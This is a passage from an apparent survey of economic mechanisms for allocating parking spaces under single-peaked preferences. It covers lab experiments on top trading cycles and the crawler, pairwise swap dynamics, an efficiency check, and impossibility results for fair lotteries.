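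The choice of environments makes the comparison of behaviour fair, but it also limits the conclusions because it leaves out every case where the two rules give different allocations. In the earlier example with three neighbours, Cleo owns the space that Ana wants and gets her own first choice only under TTC. The experiment can't show whether people like Cleo would accept the crawler or arrange a private swap beforehand. It also gave everyone single-peaked preferences, so it can't show how the gradual crawler treats people whose real preferences aren't single-peaked.

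### Is it enough to go step by step?

The gradual TTC's poor performance is surprising because other step-by-step versions of TTC have worked well. Bó and Hakimov (2020), in *Pick-an-object Mechanisms*, studied procedures in which each person picks an object from a personal menu. If the procedure later rejects her pick, she gets a new menu, and she receives the last object she picked. In laboratory tests with TTC and serial dictatorship, subjects generally played closer to the theory under these procedures, and under obviously strategy-proof ones, than when they submitted rankings.

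*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) reports the rates of honest play for TTC. In this experiment, each object had a priority order over the people, and nobody owned an object. With such priorities, TTC has an obviously strategy-proof version only if the orders are acyclic, a condition that limits how they can conflict.

| Priority orders | Submitted ranking | Pick an object | Obviously strategy-proof |
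|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | 35% | 55% | Not possible |
| Acyclic | 56% | 67% | 77% |

So picking objects one at a time raised honesty even without obvious strategy-proofness. Obvious strategy-proofness raised it by another ten points, although Zhang notes that people did not receive better objects as a result.

The gradual TTC in Osaka may have done worse because its menus make an early mistake hard to correct. When a subject's object has gone, she can choose only between its nearest remaining neighbours. Other objects may return to her menu later, whereas in Bó and Hakimov's procedures a menu can only shrink. The restricted menu does no harm to someone who starts with her favourite. But suppose Ana wants object 5 and starts with object 3. She can't switch while object 3 remains, and when it goes, she can't choose object 5 if object 4 is still there. A version that let her choose from everything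 left might have done better.

Feedback is another possible reason why stages help. In a school choice experiment, Bó and Hakimov let students apply to one school at a time and found more straightforward play. They attributed most of the gain to students learning during the round that an application had failed. Chernulich and colleagues argue that feedback can't explain their own results, because one gradual version came first and the other last even though both give subjects the same feedback. In each, a subject learns when someone else has received the object she chose, but not what any particular person did.

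This argument rules out feedback about failure, but the gradual crawler also provides feedback about success. After each exchange, an honest subject holds an object she likes better than her last one. In the gradual TTC, she holds her endowment until she leaves, so she sees no such progress. The experiment can't separate the effect of this encouragement from the effect of each choice being safe.

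Chernulich and colleagues also considered a measure of strategic complexity by the economists Nagel and Saitto. It counts the plans that remain after an agent discards every plan whose best outcome is no better than the worst outcome of another. In the static versions, where she submits a ranking, she may be able to discard only the one that puts her own object first, leaving 15 of the 16. In each gradual version, five plans remain. In the gradual TTC, these are the five possible first choices. In the gradual crawler, where no later decision has more than two options, they are plans that cover several decisions. The measure therefore wrongly predicts that both gradual versions should be easier than both static ones and equally easy as each other.

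Zhang offers an explanation that fits the results better. People may recognise the best strategy more easily when a procedure has them compare neighbouring strategies, such as two bids a dollar apart. Bidders in an ascending clock auction do this at every price, when they decide whether to leave now or stay one step longer. These auctions are also obviously strategy-proof, so we can't tell from their success which feature matters.

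An experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, which Zhang discusses, separates the two. Subjects submitted a sealed bid, then watched the price rise on a clock until it reached their bid and they dropped out. This procedure is not obviously strategy-proof, because bidders still decide everything in advance. Yet it closed about half of the gap in honest bidding between a sealed-bid auction and a clock auction in which bidders see their rivals leave. Letting subjects decide as the clock rose, which makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, closed only another 12%, which was not significant. Seeing rivals leave accounted for most of the rest. Zhang acknowledges that subjects may simply have learned from watching the clock.

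The gradual crawler also has both features, since each choice is safe and is between the object a subject holds and the one next to it. A similar experiment could separate their effects by having people submit rankings and then watch the crawler carry them out one exchange at a time. If that closed most of the gap with the gradual crawler, obvious strategy-proofness would explain less of the gradual crawler's advantage.

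### When many small decisions go wrong

An obviously strategy-proof procedure can also fail to help at all. In *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) had pairs of subjects divide 20 units of a good. Each person had an ideal amount and earned less the farther her share was from it. The goal was the uniform rule's allocation, which departs from equal shares only as far as both people want.

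In the obviously strategy-proof version, both subjects started with 10 units and chose to stay there or move one unit up or down. If they chose opposite directions, their shares kept changing by one unit at a time until someone stopped. In the direct version, they reported their ideal amounts. In a third version, they saw each other's tentative reports and could adjust their own until time ran out. In a fourth, one person reported after seeing the other's report. The experiment had 160 subjects.

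| Version | Reached the intended allocation |
|---|---|
| Live feedback on tentative reports | 73.6% |
| One after the other | 53.9% |
| Direct report | 48.7% |
| Obviously strategy-proof | 43.8% |

Subjects chose honestly in 67.8% of individual decisions under the obviously strategy-proof version, compared with 35.3% of direct reports. But one wrong decision can spoil the outcome, and some pairs had to make as many as seven correct decisions in a row. The obviously strategy-proof version reached the intended allocation in 72% of cases when subjects should have stayed at equal shares, but in only 30% when they should have moved away from them.

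Subjects made mistakes more often at the first step and when they should have stopped than while moving towards their ideal amount. At the first step, only 57% chose the right direction or correctly stayed put. Subjects who were moving towards their ideal amount and had not reached it continued more than 93% of the time, but only 61% stopped once they reached it.

The gradual crawler did much better on its first step, and with five objects people have few decisions to make. Still, the fall from 94.2% honesty on the first choice to 62.6% honesty throughout suggests that mistakes build up there as well. A street with fifty parking spaces could require far more decisions, and the Osaka experiment doesn't show whether the crawler's advantage would hold there. Brown and colleagues' results also suggest that organisers who prefer submitted rankings could show people a provisional allocation and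 let them revise their reports before a deadline. The Osaka experiment didn't offer that option, so it remains untested for the crawler and TTC on a line.

If nobody owns anything at the start, an organiser can avoid long procedures by using serial dictatorship, which needs only one decision from each person. Zhang reports that in Li's experiment, calling people up in turn produced the honest outcome in 93% of games, compared with 64% when people submitted lists. *Strategy-proofness of stochastic assignment mechanisms* (Schmelzer, 2017) compared serial dictatorship in a random order with TTC from random endowments. Serial dictatorship did better because more subjects played honestly, and obvious strategy-proofness explained part of the difference. But serial dictatorship doesn't protect owners, so where people already own their objects, the gradual crawler looks like the most promising way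 to combine simple choices with that protection.

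## Reaching efficiency through swaps between two agents

The crawler and TTC both need an organiser to collect rankings or run the stages. Agents could instead trade among themselves. In the simplest such procedure, they meet in pairs and swap objects whenever each prefers what the other has, until no two agents want to swap. Damamme and colleagues studied this procedure because it needs little coordination. Nobody has to arrange a long cycle of trades that collapses if one agent withdraws.

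The procedure always ends. Each swap moves two agents up their own rankings, and no agent can move up more than n − 1 places, so n agents can make at most n(n − 1)/2 swaps. If agents accept only swaps they like, nobody finishes with an object worse than her endowment. It is less clear whether the final allocation is efficient.

### When swaps get stuck

If agents can have any ranking, the final allocation may be inefficient. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo own spaces 1, 2 and 3. Ana ranks the spaces 2, 1, 3, Ben ranks them 3, 2, 1 and Cleo ranks them 1, 3, 2. Each agent's first choice belongs to someone who ranks that agent's space last, so no two of them will swap, although a three-way trade would give all of them their first choices.

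Allowing slightly larger trades does not solve the problem. *On the Convergence of Swap Dynamics to Pareto-Optimal Matchings* (Brandt and Wilczynski, 2024) extends the example to any number of agents, so that only a trade among all of them helps anyone.

Damamme and colleagues simulated random meetings between agents whose rankings were drawn uniformly from the n! possible ones. About 75% of runs ended at an efficient allocation with 10 agents, about half with 14, and almost none with 30. A planner who knew everyone's ranking and chose the meetings could do better, but Brandt and Wilczynski proved that it is NP-hard even to decide whether some sequence of swaps leads to an efficient allocation, so no known algorithm can solve every large case quickly.

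### Why single-peaked preferences prevent this

Damamme and colleagues proved that when preferences are single-peaked, the procedure always ends at an efficient allocation, whatever the order of the meetings. In the example, only Cleo's ranking is not single-peaked. If she ranks the spaces 1, 2, 3 instead, she is willing to swap her space 3 for Ben's space 2. She then swaps space 2 for Ana's space 1, and everyone has their first choice.

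To prove the theorem, suppose an allocation is inefficient. Then some other allocation makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. The agents whose objects differ between the two allocations form one or more cycles, in which each agent takes the object the next one holds. Because rankings have no ties, everyone in a cycle gains.

We can line up the members of one of these cycles from left to right by the objects they now hold. In the trade, the leftmost member must move right and the rightmost must move left. So somewhere in the line, a member who moves right, Ana, is immediately to the left of one who moves left, Ben. Ana holds object a and Ben holds object b. Only agents outside the cycle can hold objects between a and b.

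Ana's new object comes from a member of the cycle to her right, so it is either b or something beyond b. If it is b, she prefers b to a. If it is beyond b, then b lies between a and an object she prefers to a. A single-peaked ranking never puts the middle one of three objects last, so she again prefers b to a. By the same argument in the other direction, Ben prefers a to b. Ana and Ben therefore want to swap, so the procedure cannot have ended.

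Damamme and colleagues prove the theorem differently, by induction on the length of the cycle. Their proof uses only the fact that, among any three objects, at least one is nobody's last choice of the three. The theorem therefore also covers some groups whose rankings are not single-peaked along any common line.

Beynier, Maudet and colleagues (2021) point out in *Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* that, on the single-peaked domain, an allocation is Pareto efficient if and only if it is pair efficient. If no two agents can both gain by swapping, no larger group can gain by trading among themselves. The equivalence does not extend to pair rationality, since Ekici and Yenmez's pair-rational rule sometimes produces an allocation in which two agents would still like to swap.

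Beynier and colleagues also show that some sequence of swaps reaches the TTC allocation and another reaches the crawler's. Everyone in a TTC cycle gets her favourite among the cycle's objects. No other allocation of those objects within the group is efficient, so members who keep swapping among themselves must end up with this one. For the crawler, breaking each jump into swaps between neighbours is enough. In both cases, however, someone has to work out which agents should meet.

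Some efficient allocations that respect ownership cannot be reached through swaps. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo start with spaces 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Ana ranks the spaces 2, 3, 1 from best to worst, while Ben and Cleo both rank them 1, 2, 3. Giving Ana space 3, Ben space 1 and Cleo space 2 is efficient and makes all three better off. But only two initial swaps benefit both agents, Ana with Ben or Ana with Cleo, and after either one no pair wants to trade again.

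### How far the guarantee extends

Damamme and colleagues asked whether the guarantee also holds on some larger domain. Beynier and colleagues proved that it does not, because swaps can stop at an inefficient allocation if a domain contains every single-peaked ranking for some order and even one other ranking.

Suppose there are three spaces, and we add the ranking 3, 1, 2 and give it to Ana, who owns space 1. Ben owns space 2 and ranks the spaces 1, 2, 3. Cleo owns space 3 and ranks them 2, 3, 1. No two of them want to swap, but a three-way trade would give everyone their first choice. Beynier and colleagues prove the general case using a longer version of this cycle. The agent with the unusual ranking holds an object that she prefers to one nearer her favourite. Every other agent in the cycle holds their second choice and wants the object next to it, so only one of them wants the first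 agent's object, and that agent has nothing she likes better to offer.

The single-peaked domain is therefore maximal, but swaps also work on some domains that are not single-peaked. One example is the domain containing only the rankings 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 3-2-1. A group in which all three occur is not single-peaked under any common order, but Beynier and colleagues checked all six starting allocations for such a group and found that swaps always end in an efficient allocation. The maximality theorem does not apply because, for every order of the objects, this domain lacks some of the single-peaked rankings.

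The guarantee also depends on objects having no preferences. Brandt and Wilczynski studied markets that match people with each other, such as roommates. Single-peaked preferences still ensure that any matching where swaps stop is efficient, but swaps may never stop, because an exchange that pleases two people can make their partners want to reverse it. They restored the guarantee with the stronger assumption that everyone has a position on a line and prefers closer partners.

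### Checking efficiency in one pass

An organiser may want to know whether an existing allocation is efficient before arranging any trades. One way is to ask every pair whether they want to swap, which takes 1,225 comparisons for 50 parking spaces. Without the single-peaked assumption, the standard method looks for improving cycles of any length, and its running time also grows with the square of the number of agents. Beynier, Maudet and colleagues (2020), in *An Optimal Procedure to Check Pareto-Optimality in House Markets with Single-Peaked Preferences*, designed a faster check called the Diver. The organiser visits the agents once, from left to right, and each has three possible answers:

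1. **She wants a remaining object to her left.** The allocation is inefficient, and the check ends.
2. **She prefers the next remaining object on her right to her own.** She passes, and the organiser visits the next agent.
3. **She likes her own object best among those remaining.** She leaves with it. The organiser then goes back to the nearest agent who passed and asks whether she still prefers the next remaining object on her right. If not, she leaves with her own object, and the organiser asks the agent before her. When someone says yes, or nobody is left to ask, the organiser continues to the right.

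If everyone leaves with her own object, the allocation is efficient. The table shows an example with five agents.

| Agent | Holds | Ranking | Answer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Keeps 1 | Nobody has passed yet |
| Ben | 2 | 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | Passes | |
| Cleo | 3 | 4, 5, 3, 2, 1 | Passes | |
| Dan | 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 | Keeps 4 | Cleo still passes, because she prefers 5 to 3 |
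| Eve | 5 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Keeps 5 | Cleo keeps 3, then Ben keeps 2 |

If Eve's ranking were 3, 4, 5, 2, 1, she would ask for space 3. The check would then return "inefficient", and Cleo and Eve would indeed both gain by swapping.

During the check, the organiser never needs to ask an agent who has passed about objects on her left. She preferred an object on her right to her own, so her peak is on her right and she likes everything on her left less than what she holds. When an agent leaves, the next remaining object on the right changes only for the nearest agent who passed, so the organiser can stop going back as soon as someone says she prefers that next object to her own.

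If everyone leaves with her own object, the allocation is efficient because, as under serial dictatorship, each agent left with her favorite remaining object. If an agent asks for an object on her left, its owner and all the remaining agents between the two of them want to move right. She can take the object while each of the others moves one place right, and everyone involved gains.

The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of agents, n. During the backward steps, each "no" removes an agent for good and each "yes" ends the search, so there are at most n of each. Beynier and colleagues calculate that the agents send at most 4n bits in total, or 200 for 50 parking spaces. No method can avoid growth in proportion to n, because if a check leaves two agents unasked, those two might want to swap.

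### The order of the meetings

The swap procedure always ends at an efficient allocation, but which one it reaches can depend on the order in which agents meet. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan own spaces 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. From best to worst, Ana ranks the spaces 2, 3, 1, 4, Ben ranks them 3, 4, 2, 1, and Cleo and Dan both rank them 1, 2, 3, 4.

| Swaps | Ana gets | Ben gets | Cleo gets | Dan gets |
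|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben with Cleo, then Ana with Cleo | 2 (first choice) | 3 (first choice) | 1 (first choice) | 4 (last choice) |
| Ben with Dan, then Ana with Cleo | 3 (second choice) | 4 (second choice) | 1 (first choice) | 2 (second choice) |

Beynier and colleagues compared such outcomes by giving each agent a score of n for her first choice, n − 1 for her second, and so on down to 1 for her last. The average score is 3.25 in both rows, but the worst-off agent scores 1 in the first and 3 in the second. This gap grows with the number of agents, because one order can leave someone with her last choice when another would have given everyone her first or second choice.

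The average score cannot fall as far. When the swaps stop, at least one member of every pair prefers her own object to the other's. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so each agent prefers her object to at least (n − 1)/2 others on average, and the average score is at least (n + 1)/2. The highest possible average is n, less than twice this lower bound. Damamme and colleagues proved the bound for all rankings, and Beynier and colleagues showed that single-peaked preferences do not improve it. TTC and the crawler have the same worst case, because every individually rational rule must leave an efficient starting allocation unchanged, however low its average score.

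To see what usually happens, Beynier and colleagues simulated markets with 2 to 60 agents, 1,000 for each size, with random endowments. They generated preferences in two ways. One method made every single-peaked ranking equally likely, so most favourites lay near the middle of the line. The other made every object equally likely to be an agent's favourite, then built the rest of the ranking outwards from it at random. They compared each result with the best score any allocation could achieve in that market, regardless of who initially owned what.

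Swaps achieved more than 90% of the best possible average with the first kind of preferences and more than 96% with the second, slightly better than TTC and the crawler. The order in which agents met made little difference to the average.

The way meetings were chosen mattered much more for the worst-off agent. When favourites were spread evenly along the line, random meetings and fixed rotations gave her about half the best possible score, while giving priority to whoever currently held the lowest-ranked object brought her close to the maximum. Even random meetings did significantly better for her than TTC or the crawler. TTC removes agents as soon as they trade, which leaves fewer partners for the rest, whereas the swap procedure lets agents trade several times. Allowing three-way trades as well did not significantly improve either measure.

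These results give some support to informal trading, but TTC and the crawler are not designed to maximise either score. The scores also give the step from first to second choice the same weight as the step from ninth to tenth, though people may not value them equally. Beynier and colleagues wanted to use real preferences, but the public collection they searched had no single-peaked data set with more than five agents. Their simulated agents also accepted every swap that helped them, while real people may have reason to refuse such swaps.

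### Gaining by refusing a swap

In the earlier example, where Ana ranks the spaces 2, 3, 1 and both Ben and Cleo rank them 1, 2, 3, Ana can gain by refusing a swap that would make her better off. Suppose she meets Cleo first. If she accepts the swap, she gets space 3, her second choice, and Ben will not give her space 2 in exchange for it. If she refuses, she still has space 1 when she meets Ben, who will give her space 2, her favourite, in exchange.

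Refusing is risky for Ana unless she knows what Ben wants. If he likes space 2 best, he will refuse to swap with her, and the meetings may end with Ana still in space 1, her last choice.

An agent can also gain by accepting a swap that gives her an object she likes less. Suppose Ana and Cleo both rank the spaces 2, 3, 1, Ben ranks them 1, 2, 3, and Ana and Cleo meet first. If Cleo truthfully refuses to trade space 3 for Ana's space 1, Ana later swaps with Ben for space 2, and Cleo keeps her second choice. If Cleo accepts, she can then trade space 1, Ben's favourite, for space 2, her own favourite.

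Beynier and colleagues used this second example to prove that no procedure can be both efficient and strategy-proof if it chooses each meeting based only on earlier meetings and whether they led to swaps. For the result always to be efficient, every pair must get a chance to meet, since two agents who never meet might be the only ones who want to trade. But if every pair gets that chance, someone in Cleo's position can gain by acting against her true preferences.

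Bade saw both swaps and the crawler as improvements on TTC when preferences are single-peaked, because swaps need less central control and the crawler gives people stronger reasons to be honest. An organiser can get some of both benefits by using the crawler's neighbour-by-neighbour form, in which agents swap only with their nearest remaining neighbours and leave once they hold their favourite remaining object. The impossibility does not apply to this form, because who can meet depends on who has left, and therefore on preferences. In the first example, Ana would meet Ben before Cleo and get space 2 without refusing anyone.

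Doi and colleagues' result on single-agent manipulation is a weaker reply. It applies if an organiser collects rankings and works out the swaps in a fixed order of meetings, which makes the procedure an individually rational and pair-efficient rule. An agent then cannot improve either her best or her worst possible outcome by lying. Ana, for example, may get space 2 at best and keep space 1 at worst, whether she reports her true ranking or falsely reports 2, 1, 3 to avoid the swap with Cleo. Someone who knows nothing about the others' preferences therefore has no obvious reason to lie. But neighbours on a street often know which spaces the others want, and knowing that Ben wants hers would be enough to give Ana a reason to lie.

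## Lotteries: why equal treatment cannot be added

If Ana and Ben rank the parking spaces the same way, an organiser can treat them alike only by leaving part of the decision to chance. Lotteries require new definitions of efficiency and strategy-proofness. Under the usual definitions for lotteries, no rule for four or more agents satisfies both properties and equal treatment, even when preferences are single-peaked.

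### Comparing lotteries

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan share four spaces, labelled a, b, c and d from west to east, and nobody owns any of them. A probabilistic allocation is a table of each person's chance of getting each space. Each person's chances add up to 1, as do the chances for each space. By a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann, an organiser can carry out any such table by drawing at random from ordinary allocations, so a rule only has to specify the table.

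Equal treatment of equals requires that people who report the same ranking have the same chance of receiving each object. This is a weak requirement, because it does not apply to people whose rankings differ even slightly.

If Ana ranks the spaces a, b, c, d, we cannot tell from her ranking alone whether she would rather have b for certain or toss a coin between a and c. Economists therefore compare lotteries by stochastic dominance, which leaves some pairs of lotteries unranked. One lottery dominates another for Ana if, for every k, it gives her at least as high a chance of getting one of her k best objects. Equivalently, it gives her at least as much expected utility under any numerical values that fit her ranking. Neither b for certain nor the coin toss dominates the other, because the coin toss gives her a higher chance of getting her best object, while b for certain gives her a higher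 chance of getting one of her two best.

The two main properties carry over as follows:

- A probabilistic allocation is sd-efficient if no other one gives somebody a different lottery that dominates her present one while giving everyone else a lottery at least as good in the same sense.
- A rule is sd-strategy-proof if the lottery an agent gets by being honest always dominates, or equals, every lottery she could get by lying.

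The second property is demanding because it requires both that no lie gives a clearly better lottery and that the lottery from lying is comparable to the one from telling the truth.

### Random priority

Random priority puts the agents in a uniformly random order, and each in turn takes their favorite remaining object. It is sd-strategy-proof because every order gives a serial dictatorship and no agent's report affects the order. It treats equals equally because any two agents are equally likely to come in either order. It is also ex-post efficient, meaning that the allocation is Pareto efficient whatever order is drawn.

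However, the lottery may be inefficient before the draw. Suppose Ana and Ben rank the spaces a, b, c, d, while Cleo and Dan rank them b, a, c, d. Ana gets a if she comes first (probability 1/4) or second behind Cleo or Dan (probability 1/6). She gets b only if she comes second behind Ben (probability 1/12), because a and b are always gone by the third turn. The table compares the resulting chances with those under a better lottery.

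| Lottery | Agents | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority | Ana, Ben | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Random priority | Cleo, Dan | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Better lottery | Ana, Ben | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Better lottery | Cleo, Dan | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The organiser can run the better lottery by tossing one coin between Ana and Ben for space a, another between Cleo and Dan for space b, and a third to divide c and d between the losers. Each person's chance of getting their favourite space rises by 1/12, and their chance of getting their second choice falls by the same amount.

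Random priority misses this improvement because it requires trading chances across different results of the draw. If Ana and Ben come first, one of them takes b, and if Cleo and Dan come first, one of them takes a. Before the draw, all four would gladly exchange these chances. Afterwards, only one of these outcomes has happened, so whoever holds the wrong space has nobody to swap with.

*A Note on the Assignment Problem with Uniform Preferences* (2014) restates the result that an organiser can carry out every sd-efficient table as a draw among Pareto-efficient allocations, but this example shows that such a draw can also produce a table that is not sd-efficient. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) proves that when people with single-peaked preferences instead choose one shared outcome, such as a meeting time, a lottery is efficient before the draw exactly when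 it is efficient afterwards.

### The serial rule

In 2001 Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proposed another rule, the serial rule, which avoids this waste. It treats each object as a cake of size 1. Everyone eats at the same speed, starting with her favourite. When a cake runs out, each person eating it moves on to her favourite of the cakes that remain. The share of a cake that a person has eaten by the end is her chance of getting that object.

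In the example above, Ana and Ben eat a while Cleo and Dan eat b. Both cakes run out at the same time, and all four then share c and d. This produces the better lottery in the table.

The serial rule is always sd-efficient. Any improvement would have to include a cycle of trades, in which each person gives up some chance of one object for the same chance of an object she likes better. But under the serial rule, a person starts receiving shares of an object only after every object she likes better has run out. Each object in the cycle would therefore have to run out before the next, all the way round, which is impossible.

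The rule also treats equals equally, and it satisfies the stronger condition of envy-freeness, which means that each person's lottery dominates everyone else's according to her own ranking.

Its weakness is that people can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose there are three spaces, Ana and Ben rank them a, b, c, and Cleo ranks them b, c, a. If Ana is honest, she and Ben finish a in half the time one person would take to eat it, then join Cleo at b, half of which is left. If Ana instead reports b, a, c, she and Cleo eat b first, and she then moves to a when Ben has eaten only half of it. The table also shows what the same reports give her under random priority.

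| Rule | Ana's report | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial rule | a, b, c (honest) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Serial rule | b, a, c | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Random priority | a, b, c (honest) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Random priority | b, a, c | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Under the serial rule, the lie lowers Ana's chance of getting a, her favourite, but raises her chance of avoiding c from 2/3 to 3/4. If a is worth 1 to her and c is worth 0, she gains whenever b is worth more than 3/4. Under random priority, the same lie only shifts probability from a to b, which cannot help her.

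### Nine profiles and a contradiction

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that no rule for four or more agents satisfies equal treatment of equals, sd-efficiency and sd-strategy-proofness if agents may rank the objects in any order. Kasajima proved that no such rule exists even if preferences are single-peaked.

His proof supposes that a suitable rule exists and works out what it must do for a series of nine profiles. It uses only three rankings, abcd, bacd and bcad, which are all single-peaked, and three kinds of step:

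- **Equal treatment.** People with the same ranking have the same chances.
- **Swapping neighbours.** If someone exchanges two objects that are next to each other in her ranking, her chances of all the other objects stay the same. Her k best objects are the same before and after, except for the one value of k that separates the pair. Neither ranking may be a profitable lie for the other, so her total chance of those k objects must be the same both times.
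- **No useful trades.** If one person prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, the first cannot have a chance of b while the second has a chance of a.

The first four profiles start with everyone reporting abcd, then change one person at a time to bacd.

| Profile | Agents | Ranking | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four | abcd | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | Ana, Ben, Cleo | abcd | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
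| 2 | Dan | bacd | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | Ana, Ben | abcd | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | Cleo, Dan | bacd | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | Ana | abcd | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | Ben, Cleo, Dan | bacd | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In Profile 1, equal treatment gives everyone a 1/4 chance of each object. In Profile 2, Dan has swapped a and b in his ranking, so his chances of c and d stay at 1/4 each, and his chances of a and b add up to 1/2. If he had any chance of a, his chance of b would be below 1/2, so someone else would have some chance of b, and both would gain by trading it for Dan's chance of a. Dan therefore has a 1/2 chance of b and no chance of a, and the other three split the remaining chances of each object equally.

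Profile 3 is the earlier example. Cleo has now swapped a and b too, so her chances of c and d stay at 1/4, and Dan's must equal hers. If they had any chance of a, they would not have all of b, and there would again be a useful trade. The rule must therefore choose the better lottery, which already rules out random priority. In Profile 4, Ben also swaps a and b, and his chances of c and d stay at 1/4. Cleo and Dan must have the same chances as Ben, so a quarter of c and of d is left for Ana. She has no chance of b, because otherwise she could trade it for a chance of a.

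The next four profiles introduce the third ranking, which Dan reaches from bacd by swapping a and c.

| Profile | Agents | Ranking | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All four | bacd | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 6 | Ana, Ben, Cleo | bacd | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 6 | Dan | bcad | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 7 | Ana | abcd | 7/12 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 7 | Ben, Cleo | bacd | 5/24 | 1/3 | 5/24 | 1/4 |
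| 7 | Dan | bcad | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| 8 | Ana, Ben, Cleo | abcd | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | Dan | bcad | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Profile 6 follows from Profile 5 just as Profile 2 follows from Profile 1. Dan's chances of b and d stay at 1/4. He has no chance of a, because everyone else prefers a to c and would trade. Profile 8 follows from Profile 2, where Dan's chances of b and d were 1/2 and 1/4.

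Profile 7 differs from Profile 4 only in Dan's ranking, so his chances of b and d are still 1/3 and 1/4. It differs from Profile 6 only in Ana's ranking, so her chances of c and d are still 1/6 and 1/4. Dan has no chance of a and Ana has no chance of b, since either chance would allow a useful trade. This determines both their lotteries, and Ben and Cleo share the remaining chances.

In Profile 9, Ana and Ben report abcd, Cleo reports bacd and Dan reports bcad. We only need to look at space c.

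| Agent | Chance of c | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | 1/4 | From Profile 3, his chances of b and d stay at 1/2 and 1/4, and he has no chance of a |
| Ben | 5/24 | From Profile 7, he swapped only a and b |
| Ana | 5/24 | She has the same ranking as Ben |
| Cleo | 1/4 | From Profile 8, she swapped only a and b |

These chances add up to 11/12, but somebody must get space c. No rule can therefore have all three properties.

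Kasajima notes that the serial rule gives exactly the required chances in every profile except 7 and 9. In Profile 7, it gives Ana only a 5/9 chance of getting a or b. She can gain by falsely claiming to prefer b, which turns the profile into Profile 6 and raises that chance to 7/12.

The proof extends to more agents. Each extra agent has her own favourite space, added east of d, and the original four agents rank all the added spaces below a, b, c and d. Efficiency gives each extra agent her favourite with certainty, which leaves the same problem for the original four. The impossibility also holds when the numbers of agents and spaces differ.

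Any two of the three properties are compatible. The serial rule lacks only sd-strategy-proofness, random priority lacks only sd-efficiency, and serial dictatorship lacks only equal treatment.

### How little disagreement is enough

The three rankings in the proof all put b above c and c above d, and differ only in where they place a. *Probabilistic assignment of indivisible objects when agents have single-peaked preferences* (Chang and Chun, 2016) shows that even less disagreement is enough when there are many objects. The three properties remain incompatible if everyone has the same favourite and the same ranking of everything except the three worst objects.

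With four spaces and b as everyone's favourite, the proof uses the rankings bacd, bcad and bcda. Space a again moves through three positions while the others keep their order. The argument is the same as Kasajima's, except that the space everyone agrees about comes first instead of last. With ten spaces, no rule would work even if all ten people agreed on their seven best, in order.

For an even number of agents n, the agents' chances of receiving the last object in Chang and Chun's proof add up to 1 − 1/(n(n − 1)) instead of the required 1. The gap is 1/12 with four agents, as above, and 1/90 with ten. It shrinks as n grows, but we can't infer from this how close a rule could come to having all three properties.

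If the shared favourite is at one end of the line, single-peakedness makes everyone's ranking identical. Giving everyone an equal chance of each object then satisfies all three requirements. An organiser cannot expect to escape the impossibility with a group that only mostly agrees.

### What an organiser can give up

With three agents, random priority satisfies efficiency, strategy-proofness and equal treatment even if every ranking is possible, because the waste in the earlier example requires at least four agents, two on each side.

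Larger groups can also avoid the conflict if everyone ranks the objects the same way but some people would rather have nothing than a low-ranked object. For example, suppose everyone waiting for an appointment prefers an earlier one, but each person has a deadline after which an appointment is useless. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2002 that only the serial rule has all three properties in this case. The result applies to some queues, but not to a street where people work in different buildings and want different parking spaces.

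A third possibility is to weaken strategy-proofness so that it forbids only lies that give the liar a dominating lottery. This weaker condition allows Ana's lie in the three-space example, because the lie lowers her chance of getting her favourite. When rankings have no ties, the serial rule satisfies the weaker condition as well as sd-efficiency and envy-freeness. However, people who like two objects almost equally may still have a reason to lie, and this is quite likely under single-peaked preferences when neighbouring spaces are only a few steps apart.

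Even this option is unavailable when people can be indifferent between spaces. Suppose Ana ranks b first, then the spaces on either side of it, a and c, equally, then d. Ben and Cleo rank the spaces b, c, a, d, and Dan ranks them b, c, d, a. Kasajima shows that any envy-free and sd-efficient rule must give Ana a 1/4 chance of b, a 5/9 chance of a and no chance of c. If she falsely claims to prefer c to a, her chance of b stays the same, but her chance of a or c rises to 7/12. The lie benefits her whatever values she places on the spaces, so no rule satisfies even the weak condition together with envy-freeness and sd-efficiency. Chang and Chun found that this version of the impossibility also holds when everyone has the same favourite.

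Asking people how much they like each object, instead of only how they rank them, does not help in general either. According to *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016), Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that no rule using such reports can be efficient and strategy-proof in terms of expected utility and also treat everyone equally. Brandl and colleagues used a computer to prove a related impossibility for groups that choose one shared outcome and may be indifferent between outcomes, which holds even with the weak form of strategy-proofness. The serial rule shows that this second result does not extend to dividing objects when nobody is indifferent between them.

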